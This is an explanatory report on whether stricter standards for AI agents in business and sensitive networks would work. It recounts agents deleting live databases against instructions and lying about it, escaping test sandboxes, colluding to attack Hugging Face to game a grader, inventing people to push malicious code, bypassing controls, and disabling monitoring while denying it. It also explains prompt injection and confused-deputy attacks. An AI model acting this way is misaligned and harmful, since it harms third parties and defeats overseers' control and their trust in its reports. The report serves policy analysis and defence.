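# Safety standards for AI agents in business and sensitive networks: would stricter rules work, and who could set them?

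## What are AI agents in business networks, and what is a safety standard?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it take actions towards a goal as well as produce text. For example, an agent might draft an email to a supplier, send it, read the reply and place the order, whereas a chatbot would only draft the email. Companies now connect agents to customer databases, code repositories and financial software, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The article responds to a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models broke out of test environments, some of them into other organisations' systems.

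A standard is a written specification of what a product or organisation must do. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a purchaser requires it. People disagree most about standards for agents in sensitive networks, those whose failure or exposure could endanger lives, essential services, large sums of money or confidential records.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to keep its wards supplied with examination gloves. The agent is built around a language model, which only takes in text and puts out text. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the hospital, which uses the agent in its own systems, is the deployer.

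A timer starts the agent at six in the morning. The software around the model gives it a page of instructions in plain English: keep two weeks of stock, buy only from approved suppliers, and send any order above £5,000 to the purchasing manager. It also gives the model the agent's memory, a file of notes from earlier runs, because the model itself keeps nothing between runs. The model then writes a request to open the purchasing mailbox. A tool, which is a small program for one kind of action, opens the mailbox and copies the new messages into the model's input. The tool needs credentials to do this, meaning a password or access key that the mail server accepts.

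One message comes from the usual glove supplier, who has run out and offers a thicker glove at a higher price. The model writes another request, to the stock database, and learns that nine days' supply remains. It looks up a second approved supplier, finds ordinary gloves, and writes an order for 40 cartons at £3,600. The order is under the limit, so the ordering tool submits it. The model adds a line to the memory file and stops, all without any member of staff reading or clicking anything.

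An ordinary reordering program might contain the rule "if stock falls below 20 cartons, order 40". The program is cruder than the agent, but a programmer can read the rule and know what the program will do on any day. The agent contains no such rule. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small difference in a supplier's phrasing can change the decision, so the same agent with the same stock might buy the thicker gloves on Tuesday.

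*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the developer Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. The agent found speciality drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system then lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its success in one office did not predict its performance in the next, which is a problem for any standard that would certify an agent after a single test.

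The old reordering program treats a supplier's email as data, if it reads email at all. A language model, however, receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider can therefore write "our bank details have changed, please update your records", and the agent may do so. Security specialists call this prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads cause it to act for someone other than its user.

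An agent could also submit a hundred orders while the purchasing manager reads one. Each step builds on the one before, so an agent that misreads a pack size today will plan tomorrow's order around the mistake.

One remedy is to make the agent stop and ask a person, and many deployers have done that. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of the deployed agents in its survey took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 16 of its 20 case studies used task sequences that staff had set in advance. But asking becomes less effective as it becomes more frequent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners grant permissions, one interviewee at first worried about each request but after a while noticed only that the agent was "asking for similar permissions". *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that review gets worse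 when requests are frequent or hurried.

It also matters when an agent asks for approval. A manager who approves the plan "reorder gloves" will not catch an order for 400 instead of 40. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point, and adds that if an agent asks only after an irreversible act, the exchange is "notification rather than control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is.

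### How many organisations use agents, and what the agents may do

Nobody has a good official count. Government statistics mostly measure AI in general:

- In the UK, the ONS, the national statistics office, found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026. Its breakdown by technology has a line for language models (18%) and none for agents.
- In the US, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the share of firms using AI at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers count for more.
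- In and around New York, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in August 2026 that they used AI, most of them with modest investments, as Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports.

Consultancies' surveys of agent use are useful, but these firms sell advice on the subject and poll managers about their own organisations. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Use also varies between functions within firms. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, drawing on the same 1,719 responses, puts use of agents at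 scale at 12% in IT, where they are most common, and 3% in manufacturing.

The best figures on what agents are permitted to do come from a survey that EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, published on 3 December. EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, and EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports the results. Some 83% used agents for lower-risk internal work. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations, and sign and execute contracts at 19%. At 21%, they could start financial transactions, as the hospital agent does when it spends money without asking.

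In the same survey, only 65% of the leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents. Nearly all (99%) reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year that needed someone to step in. That figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because EY did not ask how serious the problems were, and a misaddressed email might count.

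*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a larger survey, in which more than half of 3,600 managers said their AI could act without routine review. The survey is less useful than it looks because the managers seem to have been describing automation in general. The figure for robotic process automation, which mostly follows fixed scripts, was 56%, close to the 59% for chatbots and virtual agents.

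### From guidance to law

People use "standard" loosely for several kinds of rule, which differ mostly in what happens to an organisation that ignores them. For example, a standard might require a member of staff to confirm a change to a supplier's bank details by telephone before an agent makes it.

| Form | How the requirement reaches the hospital | What follows if the hospital ignores it |
|---|---|---|
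| Guidance | A health ministry recommends it | Nothing directly |
| Voluntary standard | A standards organisation includes it in a published specification | Nothing, unless someone else insists on the standard |
| Certification | An assessor confirms that the hospital meets the standard | The hospital has no certificate to show |
| Contract term | An insurer makes it a condition of cover | The insurer may refuse a claim |
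| Regulation | A law or regulator orders hospitals to do it | A fine, or an order to switch the agent off |
| Liability | A supplier whose payment went astray sues | Damages, if a court finds the hospital at fault |

A contract term or a regulation is a binding rule, because a breach carries a penalty. Liability differs because it is decided after harm has occurred, and the requirement need not have been written down beforehand. A court may well look at published standards, though, when it decides what a careful hospital would have done.

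The weaker forms already exist for AI. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued joint guidance urging financial firms to plan for cyber risks from the most advanced models, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme, described in its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, to encourage "industry-led" technical standards for agents, which would be voluntary.

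It is harder to say how much a certificate adds, but British figures on ordinary cyber security give a sense of how many firms take precautions without getting certified. Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that covers five areas of basic technical protection. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's technology department, found that 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, while 5% held the certificate. Only 17% had heard of the scheme. Many firms evidently take the precautions for their own reasons, but for most of the 24%, the only evidence is the firm's own report.

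### Write, compel, check, punish

A standard will change what a reluctant organisation does only if someone writes it, someone with authority makes it compulsory, someone checks compliance, and someone punishes breaches. Regulators call the compliance check a conformity assessment, and it can be a test, an audit or a self-declaration.

The telephone rule is weaker if any of the four parts is missing. If it isn't compulsory, a hospital short of staff will skip it. If no one checks, the hospital can adopt the rule on paper and let the agent carry on as before. If failing the audit has no consequences, the hospital can ignore the auditor's report. And if the text is vague ("take appropriate steps to verify changes"), it is hard to oblige anyone to follow it, check whether they have, or penalize them if they haven't.

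One body seldom does all four. Engineers in industry have most of the skill needed to write a good technical specification, while legislatures, regulators, courts and large purchasers have the power to compel and punish. NIST's programme covers only the writing. The European Union's AI Act makes duties compulsory, but it leaves much of the detail to standards and codes that industry helps to draft, and divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues think that agents strain both arrangements, because industry involvement could dilute the requirements, and confusion over which authority should step in could mean that none does so in time.

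### Reliability, security and control

A standard for agents can be designed to ensure reliability, security or control. A reliable agent does the task correctly each time, a secure agent resists attackers, and a controlled agent stays within the authority its deployer gave it.

The hospital agent can fail at any one of these while doing well on the others. If it orders size S gloves when the wards need L, it is unreliable, though nobody has attacked it and it has broken no limit. If it pays a fraudster because of a forged email, it may have carried out the forged instruction flawlessly. If it needs £8,000 of gloves and places two £4,000 orders to get around the £5,000 limit, the wards get the right gloves at a good price and no outsider is involved, but the agent has evaded the one check on its spending. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that breach its limits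 without an instruction from its operator or an attacker.

These problems need different remedies. A test of order accuracy would catch the wrong glove size but not the split order. Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage from a forged email or an agent that oversteps, but it would not prevent an order for the wrong glove size. Existing rules also cover some of these problems better than others. In Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while its accompanying voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models asks for extensive precautions against misuse and cyber attack.

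### Who owes what

The developer decides how the model is trained and how well it resists planted instructions, and the hospital can change neither. The hospital decides which mailboxes and accounts the agent can reach, how much it may spend, and who reviews its work. Often there is a software company between them that built the purchasing product on the developer's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides oversight duties along these lines. Developers should build the means for an agent to pause and ask for human input, and deployers should choose when to use them. Where agents hand work to other agents or cross from one organisation to another, whoever runs the coordinating software should monitor the whole chain.

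If a standard gives a duty to a party that can't carry it out, it will produce paperwork instead of safety. Testing is the clearest example. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no one can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that thorough testing of long action sequences costs more than most deployers can afford. If that is right, few hospitals could comply with a rule that required them to test an agent fully before use. It would be more practical to require them to restrict the agent's credentials and supervise it while it runs, since they control both.

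The law does not always regulate an agent according to what it can access. Most of the AI Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that are part of certain regulated products or are intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that buys gloves probably fits neither description, even if it has working credentials for a hospital's network.

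## What has gone wrong with agents, and would a standard have prevented it?

An agent's access matters a great deal, because most of the real harm on record involved no attacker and no forbidden purpose. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked them against the most detailed sources they could access. They kept 199 in which an action the agent chose did harm or served an attacker. In 72 of these, the harm happened in the real world rather than in a researcher's demonstration or a developer's test, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Typically, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

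The paper gives each incident one of nine root causes, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside manipulation | 104 | At most 11 |
| Uninstructed action | 35 | 17 |
| Plain error | 33 | At least 23 |
| Excess permission | 27 | 21 |

Plain error mostly means acting on the wrong file, database or recipient. Excess permission means the agent could do something drastic without the confirmation or limit an employee would have faced. Uninstructed action means the agent went beyond its task or broke an explicit rule.

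The columns differ so much because security researchers publish the attacks they invent. Of the 199 incidents, 89 are demonstrations on products already on sale, and all but one of those involve an adversary. Someone drafting a standard from the full list would therefore concentrate on attackers, rather than on the permissions and mistakes that are prominent in the cases of real harm.

A rule could have prevented an incident only if it required something that would have interrupted the events and applied to the organisation that made the decisive choice. Its drafters would also have needed unusual foresight, unless careful organisations were already doing what the rule required and the drafters only had to write down existing practice.

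### Deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent from the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a network for software entrepreneurs, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then gave a false account of what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a case from the spring of 2026 in which another agent deleted a live database in nine seconds.

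A standard that required clear written instructions would not have helped SaaStr, whose instructions were already clear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* puts the lesson as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." A more useful standard would have required SaaStr to keep development work away from live data and have a person confirm any large deletion. Both were ordinary practice in software long before agents.

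Wang and colleagues tested the first of these. They rebuilt the Replit case offline in two versions, one where running the software project's tests wiped 1,206 live records and one where the tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the records in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second. Across 108 such reconstructions, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% when the hazard was absent.

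Current models still make these mistakes fairly often when the hazard is there, as the 18% to 33% shows. That range is more informative than the 1%, because the researchers designed the safe copies so that even a reckless agent could not do the damage.

Requiring a user to approve actions first also worked well, and none of the five models caused harm. But the user was simulated and approved only what the task required. Real staff get used to approving requests, so a confirmation rule would probably prevent less harm in an office than it did in the experiment. There is little evidence from real organisations on this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found incident reports and individual companies' accounts of containment, but no controlled comparison.

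A rule that applied only to SaaStr would have been an indirect way to prevent the deletion, because Replit supplied both the agent and the platform it worked on. If Replit had kept test and live data separate by default, all its customers would have benefited, including those who had never thought about the problem.

It's less obvious that the rule needed to be binding. A company that loses its own database has a strong reason to prevent another loss, and it probably lacked knowledge or attention beforehand. Published guidance and better default settings could make up for much of that. The case for a binding rule is stronger when the damage falls on someone else.

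### Test environments that were not sealed

Developers test their models' hacking ability against practice targets, usually on an isolated network. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could plausibly have reached the internet. Anthropic found three real-world incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. The models had been told in their instructions that the environment had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

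Other developers had the same problem because of contractors' mistakes. ComplexDiscovery reports that an outside evaluator's misconfiguration gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. According to The News, OpenAI disclosed a case that began with a misconfiguration by Irregular, a third-party testing firm.

Anthropic described its incidents as an operational failure, not an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay in the test set-up rather than the model's aims. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues more broadly that the word "rogue" hides causes that engineers could fix, such as weak infrastructure and narrow objectives. This is a fair point, but the model also matters, because the same gap in a network is more dangerous with a model that carries on after recognising that its target is real. Google's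 Gemini also got into three outside systems, but it stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026).

A rule requiring someone to verify that a hacking test is isolated before it runs, and to monitor outgoing traffic during it, might have caught the errors if it bound the testing firms as well as the developers. A rule requiring only that tests be isolated would have added nothing here, because the testers already intended to isolate them. Canada's national AI safety institute has since published guidance on keeping agents from doing harm beyond their intended tasks. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* explains that organisations can adapt this guidance to their own level of risk.

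### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began on 12 May 2026, when an OpenAI agent in training left a note in an internal software repository asking other agents for a missing file, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). Agents later used the repository to communicate, and from 26 May they could reach the internet. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board, but four days later agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym set the board up again.

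OpenAI had started those ExploitGym experiments on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that investigated the incident with the independent evaluator METR. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also divided the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one agent that ran short of computing budget and handed its work to a successor, which then assigned jobs to others. No person had told the agents to communicate, divide the work or attack Hugging Face, which reported that they reached internal datasets and service credentials.

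The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face's forensic team thought the agents expected to find the test's solutions there. METR concluded that they most often joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scorer. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check their method. The dispute matters for training the behaviour away, but less for a containment rule, which would have had to stop the same traffic whatever the motive.

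Training and instructions gave only partial protection. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". Others joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope. Wang and colleagues recreated the first stage with 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because a key had gone to another agent. Of the 35 without a key, 11 posted requests on a shared message board listed in the configuration, but none of 70 agents posted when the configuration listed a read-only page instead. In a further run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. A standard would evidently do better to require removing the shared service than to forbid its use.

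The four days after the outage are when a rule is most likely to have changed the outcome. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber security), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. One of its ten voluntary practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. If OpenAI had been required to do that in July, it would have had to find out what had overloaded the service before launching tens of thousands more agents, and it would probably have found the message board. Investigating an outage before restarting is normal practice in computing, but no agency had yet written it down for agents in training.

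A standard could also require every agent to have a working way to stop and report failure. Such a rule would be easy to implement, but hardly anyone would have thought to write it in 2025. Agents in the ExploitGym tests started looking for ways to cheat after getting tasks they could not complete. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* reviewed 22 incidents and found six in which the task was impossible within the permitted scope. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command for doing so was misconfigured, and it "attempted to give up seven more times".

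### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. Australian officials did not learn of it until September.

A reconstruction by Wang and colleagues suggests that this agent was not unusual. They gave five models a browser with a saved login, and the models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. None did so in 30 sessions without the hazard. The researchers could not see OpenAI's logs, so the original case may have differed in important ways. Still, the result suggests that the remedy is to limit what the agent can reach, and least privilege was already accepted practice.

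To prevent this incident, a standard would have had to bind OpenAI. A standard for organisations that deploy agents would not have applied to Services Australia, the agency affected, because it was not using one. Ordinary cyber security rules for government websites might have helped, whether the visitor was a person or an agent.

A duty to report would have shortened the delay, but it would not have prevented the access. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Australian prime minister's department, found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting. It also found that officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them to recognise an incident of this kind.

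### The British institute's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

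In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and it cautions that the 19 actions are not independent failures, because most belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. It also can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

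Unlike Anthropic and Meta, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to test the models at their most capable. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

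Part of the problem was a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. But The News reports that OpenAI says the prompt forbade both of its agent's actions. If OpenAI is right, this is another case in which an agent did not follow an instruction.

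AISI already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except hacking tests. It had judged the risk of that exception acceptable with earlier models, and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A standard could easily have contained the same exception, because realistic tests are useful and the people who run them would have asked for it. To prevent this incident, a standard would have had to make testers justify internet access again for each generation of models. It would also have had to apply to a public body, and most proposed AI rules are about companies.

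### Attacks from outside

Prompt injection dominates research on agent security but rarely appears in cases of real-world harm. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, researchers used it in 76 of the 89 attacks they demonstrated, and 44 of those 76 disclosed data. Only two of the catalogue's 72 cases of real-world harm involved prompt injection.

Attackers may not have tried it yet, or victims may not notice or may keep quiet. The models may also have improved. When Wang and colleagues replayed attacks that use planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm, but DeepSeek's model did harm in 28% of sessions.

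Malicious tools and software components were much more dangerous. Agents often load small programs published by other people, and some of these are malicious from the start or become so after an update. The five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions that replicated such cases. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, already recommends that organisations validate outside tools before deployment, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. A single check would miss later changes to a tool, so a standard would need to require new approval after each one. The duty would fall on the deployer, or on the software company that assembles the product.

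Some of the outsiders may be agents. In the AISI tests, one agent tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other companies' AI systems might read and follow them. A deployer would need the same protection against such agents as against a human fraudster.

### Who would have had to obey?

| Case | Most useful requirement | Accepted practice at the time? | Who had to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
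| SaaStr's database | Keep live data out of the agent's reach | Yes | Replit, then SaaStr |
| Anthropic's and Meta's tests | Verify isolation before a run | Yes | The developer and its testing firm |
| Hugging Face | Investigate and secure before restarting | In computing generally, but not yet written down for agents | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Limit the agent's access | Yes | OpenAI |
| AISI's tests | Justify internet access and watch runs live | Partly, with an exception for hacking tests | A government institute |
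| Malicious tools | Approve each tool, and again after changes | The first approval, yes | The deployer or its software supplier |

Deployers already had guidance before the summer of 2026. In May, cyber security agencies from five countries advised organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access to critical systems, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes the agencies' advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly".

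If the law had required every deployer to follow that advice, agents would probably have deleted fewer databases. But the requirement would not have protected Hugging Face, Services Australia or the volunteer whom AISI's test agent tried to deceive, because none of them had deployed the agent involved. The American agencies addressed organisations that train and test agents, but only in October, and the practices they set out are voluntary. A hospital could follow a strict standard for its own purchasing agent and still suffer a break-in by an agent from a laboratory it has never dealt with. In August, ASD (2026) told providers of online services to consider that agents might find and exploit their vulnerabilities at speed and scale.

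The laboratory incidents don't show that a standard should cover only developers. They are the most alarming because of what the agents could and would do, but their measured damage has been modest so far. AISI found no real-world harm, and the Australian review described the gaps exposed by the Medicare case as more important than its immediate effects. Lost data is the most common real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, at 32 of the 72 cases, and much of it came from coding agents in everyday use. A rule that applied only to developers' laboratories would not have prevented most of those cases.

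### The cases nobody publishes

These counts can't show what proportion of all agent failures a standard would prevent, because the published cases are unrepresentative. Nearly all the leaders in EY's survey reported a recent problem or near miss with agents, though many of these were probably trivial. Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains only 17 incidents with enterprise agents worldwide over almost two years. In 15 of them the cause was an untrusted instruction, the kind of attack that researchers like to demonstrate. The public record contains almost nothing about the ordinary failures of agents in banks, hospitals and utilities, the organisations that a standard for sensitive networks would mostly govern.

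Laboratory incidents come to light more often because a few organisations look for them. Anthropic found its six runs by reviewing 141,006, and a company that reviewed none would not have found them. Sometimes outsiders find incidents. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) describes an attempt that the research firm Transluce made public, though Canada said it had no indication that its systems were compromised. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

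The reports that do appear often contain incorrect details. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records. According to one headline, an agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Eligible incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, and those without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. But more organisations were using agents by then, and more journalists were interested in them. Nobody knows how many agents were running in either year, so the rate of failure per agent could have fallen while the number of incidents doubled. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings. That would improve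 the record of incidents at AI developers, but a bank or hospital whose agent deleted the wrong file could still choose not to disclose it.

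## What would a stricter standard require?

The main proposals for agent safety from 2026 have similar requirements. Each agent should have its own identity and a person accountable for it. It should have only the access it needs for its task, and software outside the model should enforce the limits. A person should approve consequential actions, the logs should reveal any tampering, and staff should have an emergency stop. Deployers should test an agent before use and after changes, and someone should report serious incidents.

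Three documents, none of them currently binding, cover most of what a stricter standard would require. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations that build or use agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for laboratories. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes new laws, and the company's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass safety legislation in the first half of 2027, according to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026).

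The evidence for the requirements is uneven. Experiments on agents support the requirement to restrict their access. The evidence for most of the other requirements comes from incidents where they were missing and from long experience with employees and ordinary software.

### An identity and an owner

Under this requirement, the hospital's purchasing agent would have its own account in each system, and the hospital would name an employee responsible for its actions. If the agent used the manager's account instead, the records would show the manager placing every order. With a separate account, staff could give the agent narrow permissions, see what it had done, and shut off its access without locking out the manager.

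The agent's password or key also needs protection. ASD warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations store carelessly, share between agents or never change. An attacker with the key appears to every other system to be the agent.

A separate identity does little good if the account has too many permissions. The same guidance describes a procurement agent much like the hospital's, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's normal work, so the organisation is slow to notice. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because someone without authority gets an authorised program to act for them.

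Most of the work is administrative. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, advises organisations to catalogue every account, key and delegated permission that belongs to software before an incident occurs. This is easy for a hospital with one agent but harder where agents create other agents to do parts of a task, because someone has to decide whether each short-lived agent needs its own identity and owner. Microsoft would require both for every agent. NIST is still working on the design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues its series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation.

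### Least privilege and limits outside the model

The hospital put its £5,000 limit in the instructions the model reads each morning, which the model will usually follow. But if the ordering system itself refuses any order above £5,000 without the manager's approval, the limit holds even when the model misreads or ignores the instruction.

There is good evidence for this difference. Zorz (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the limits on the agents' scope were in the task prompt and the network did not enforce them. Wang and colleagues' experiment with a shared message board also supported removing the means over forbidding its use.

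Limits outside the model can also fail, usually because someone set them up wrongly. Canada's AI safety institute names misconfiguration as the primary cause in seven of eight documented containment incidents, Zorz reports. Microsoft has a large security department, but its own agent for maintaining cloud services bypassed controls to get credentials, then stored them outside the intended process. The American agencies advise laboratories to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which is probably the right assumption for anyone using a capable model.

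The timing of permission checks matters. ASD warns against checking only when the agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. An agent can also act on an outdated approval through an honest mistake. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a procurement agent that retrieves an old supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company no longer on the organisation's approved list. No software checks the list when the agent sends the order.

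A stricter standard could also require a program to judge each action just before the agent takes it. ToolSafe, one such system covered in a review by Koch and Wellbrock, cut harmful actions by 65% on average. It also helped agents under prompt injection attack complete more of their legitimate work. About a third of the harmful actions still went through, so a filter like this can add to hard limits but can't adequately replace them.

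Least privilege can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. The purchasing agent must be able to place orders, so it can place two £4,000 orders to avoid the £5,000 limit. A rule that applies to each order separately will allow both. The hospital would need a rule about the sequence, such as a weekly total for each supplier, and software that keeps a running total. Koch and Wellbrock review research that supports this approach in general on the grounds that fixed permissions can't govern a system whose acceptable next step depends on what it has already done.

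The main drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. Koch and Wellbrock describe a policy that blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, even one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. If the hospital's two approved glove suppliers both run out, a strict limit leaves the wards without gloves until a person intervenes. The standard therefore needs to allow exceptions, each of which an agent or a fraudster might exploit.

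### Human approval

The agencies' guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch, but someone still has to decide which actions those are. In a case that ASD discussed in August 2026, an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The stakes were low, but the case suggests two sensible tests: whether the agent can reverse the action, and whether the action affects someone who never agreed to the agent's involvement. For the hospital, a payment to a new bank account counts as high-impact under both tests.

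The usual objection to requiring approval is that people approve requests by habit, so the requirement adds only a click and a record of whom to blame. This is largely right when requests are frequent. Staff who see one harmless request after another tend to stop weighing them, as the interview in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggested. Wang and colleagues got a good result with approval, but their simulated user never got careless, so an office could expect to do no better.

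Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because of the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). He was describing monitoring rather than approval, but human attention limits both. A hospital has far fewer resources than these companies, so it can't have people read everything its agents do either.

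The best way to keep human approval meaningful is to require it much less often. Suppose a hospital's agents place 60 orders a day. A manager who spends two minutes on each will spend two hours a day approving orders, and will soon stop reading them. If only the three most consequential orders need approval, reviewing them with the same care takes six minutes. Hard limits make this possible because they handle routine cases without anyone's approval.

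The approval screen should also show the manager the supplier, bank account, quantity, price, and usual order size, all taken from the ordering system rather than from the agent. An agent that has misread a pack size will repeat the mistake when it describes the order, and ASD notes that some AI systems have given false information about their actions. A manager who sees "400 cartons (usual order: 40)" is much more likely to catch the error than one who sees "routine glove order".

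A standard could also require the hospital to test its reviewers by inserting a few bad requests each month and counting how many the manager rejects. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. These tests would make the vague duty of "meaningful oversight" measurable, although staff might resent them and the hospital would have to make sure that no test order reached a supplier.

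### Records and an emergency stop

An agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence. Replit's agent gave a false account after it deleted SaaStr's database. According to Zorz, two of OpenAI's coding agents disabled alerts or removed a monitoring connection in 2026, and one of them denied it.

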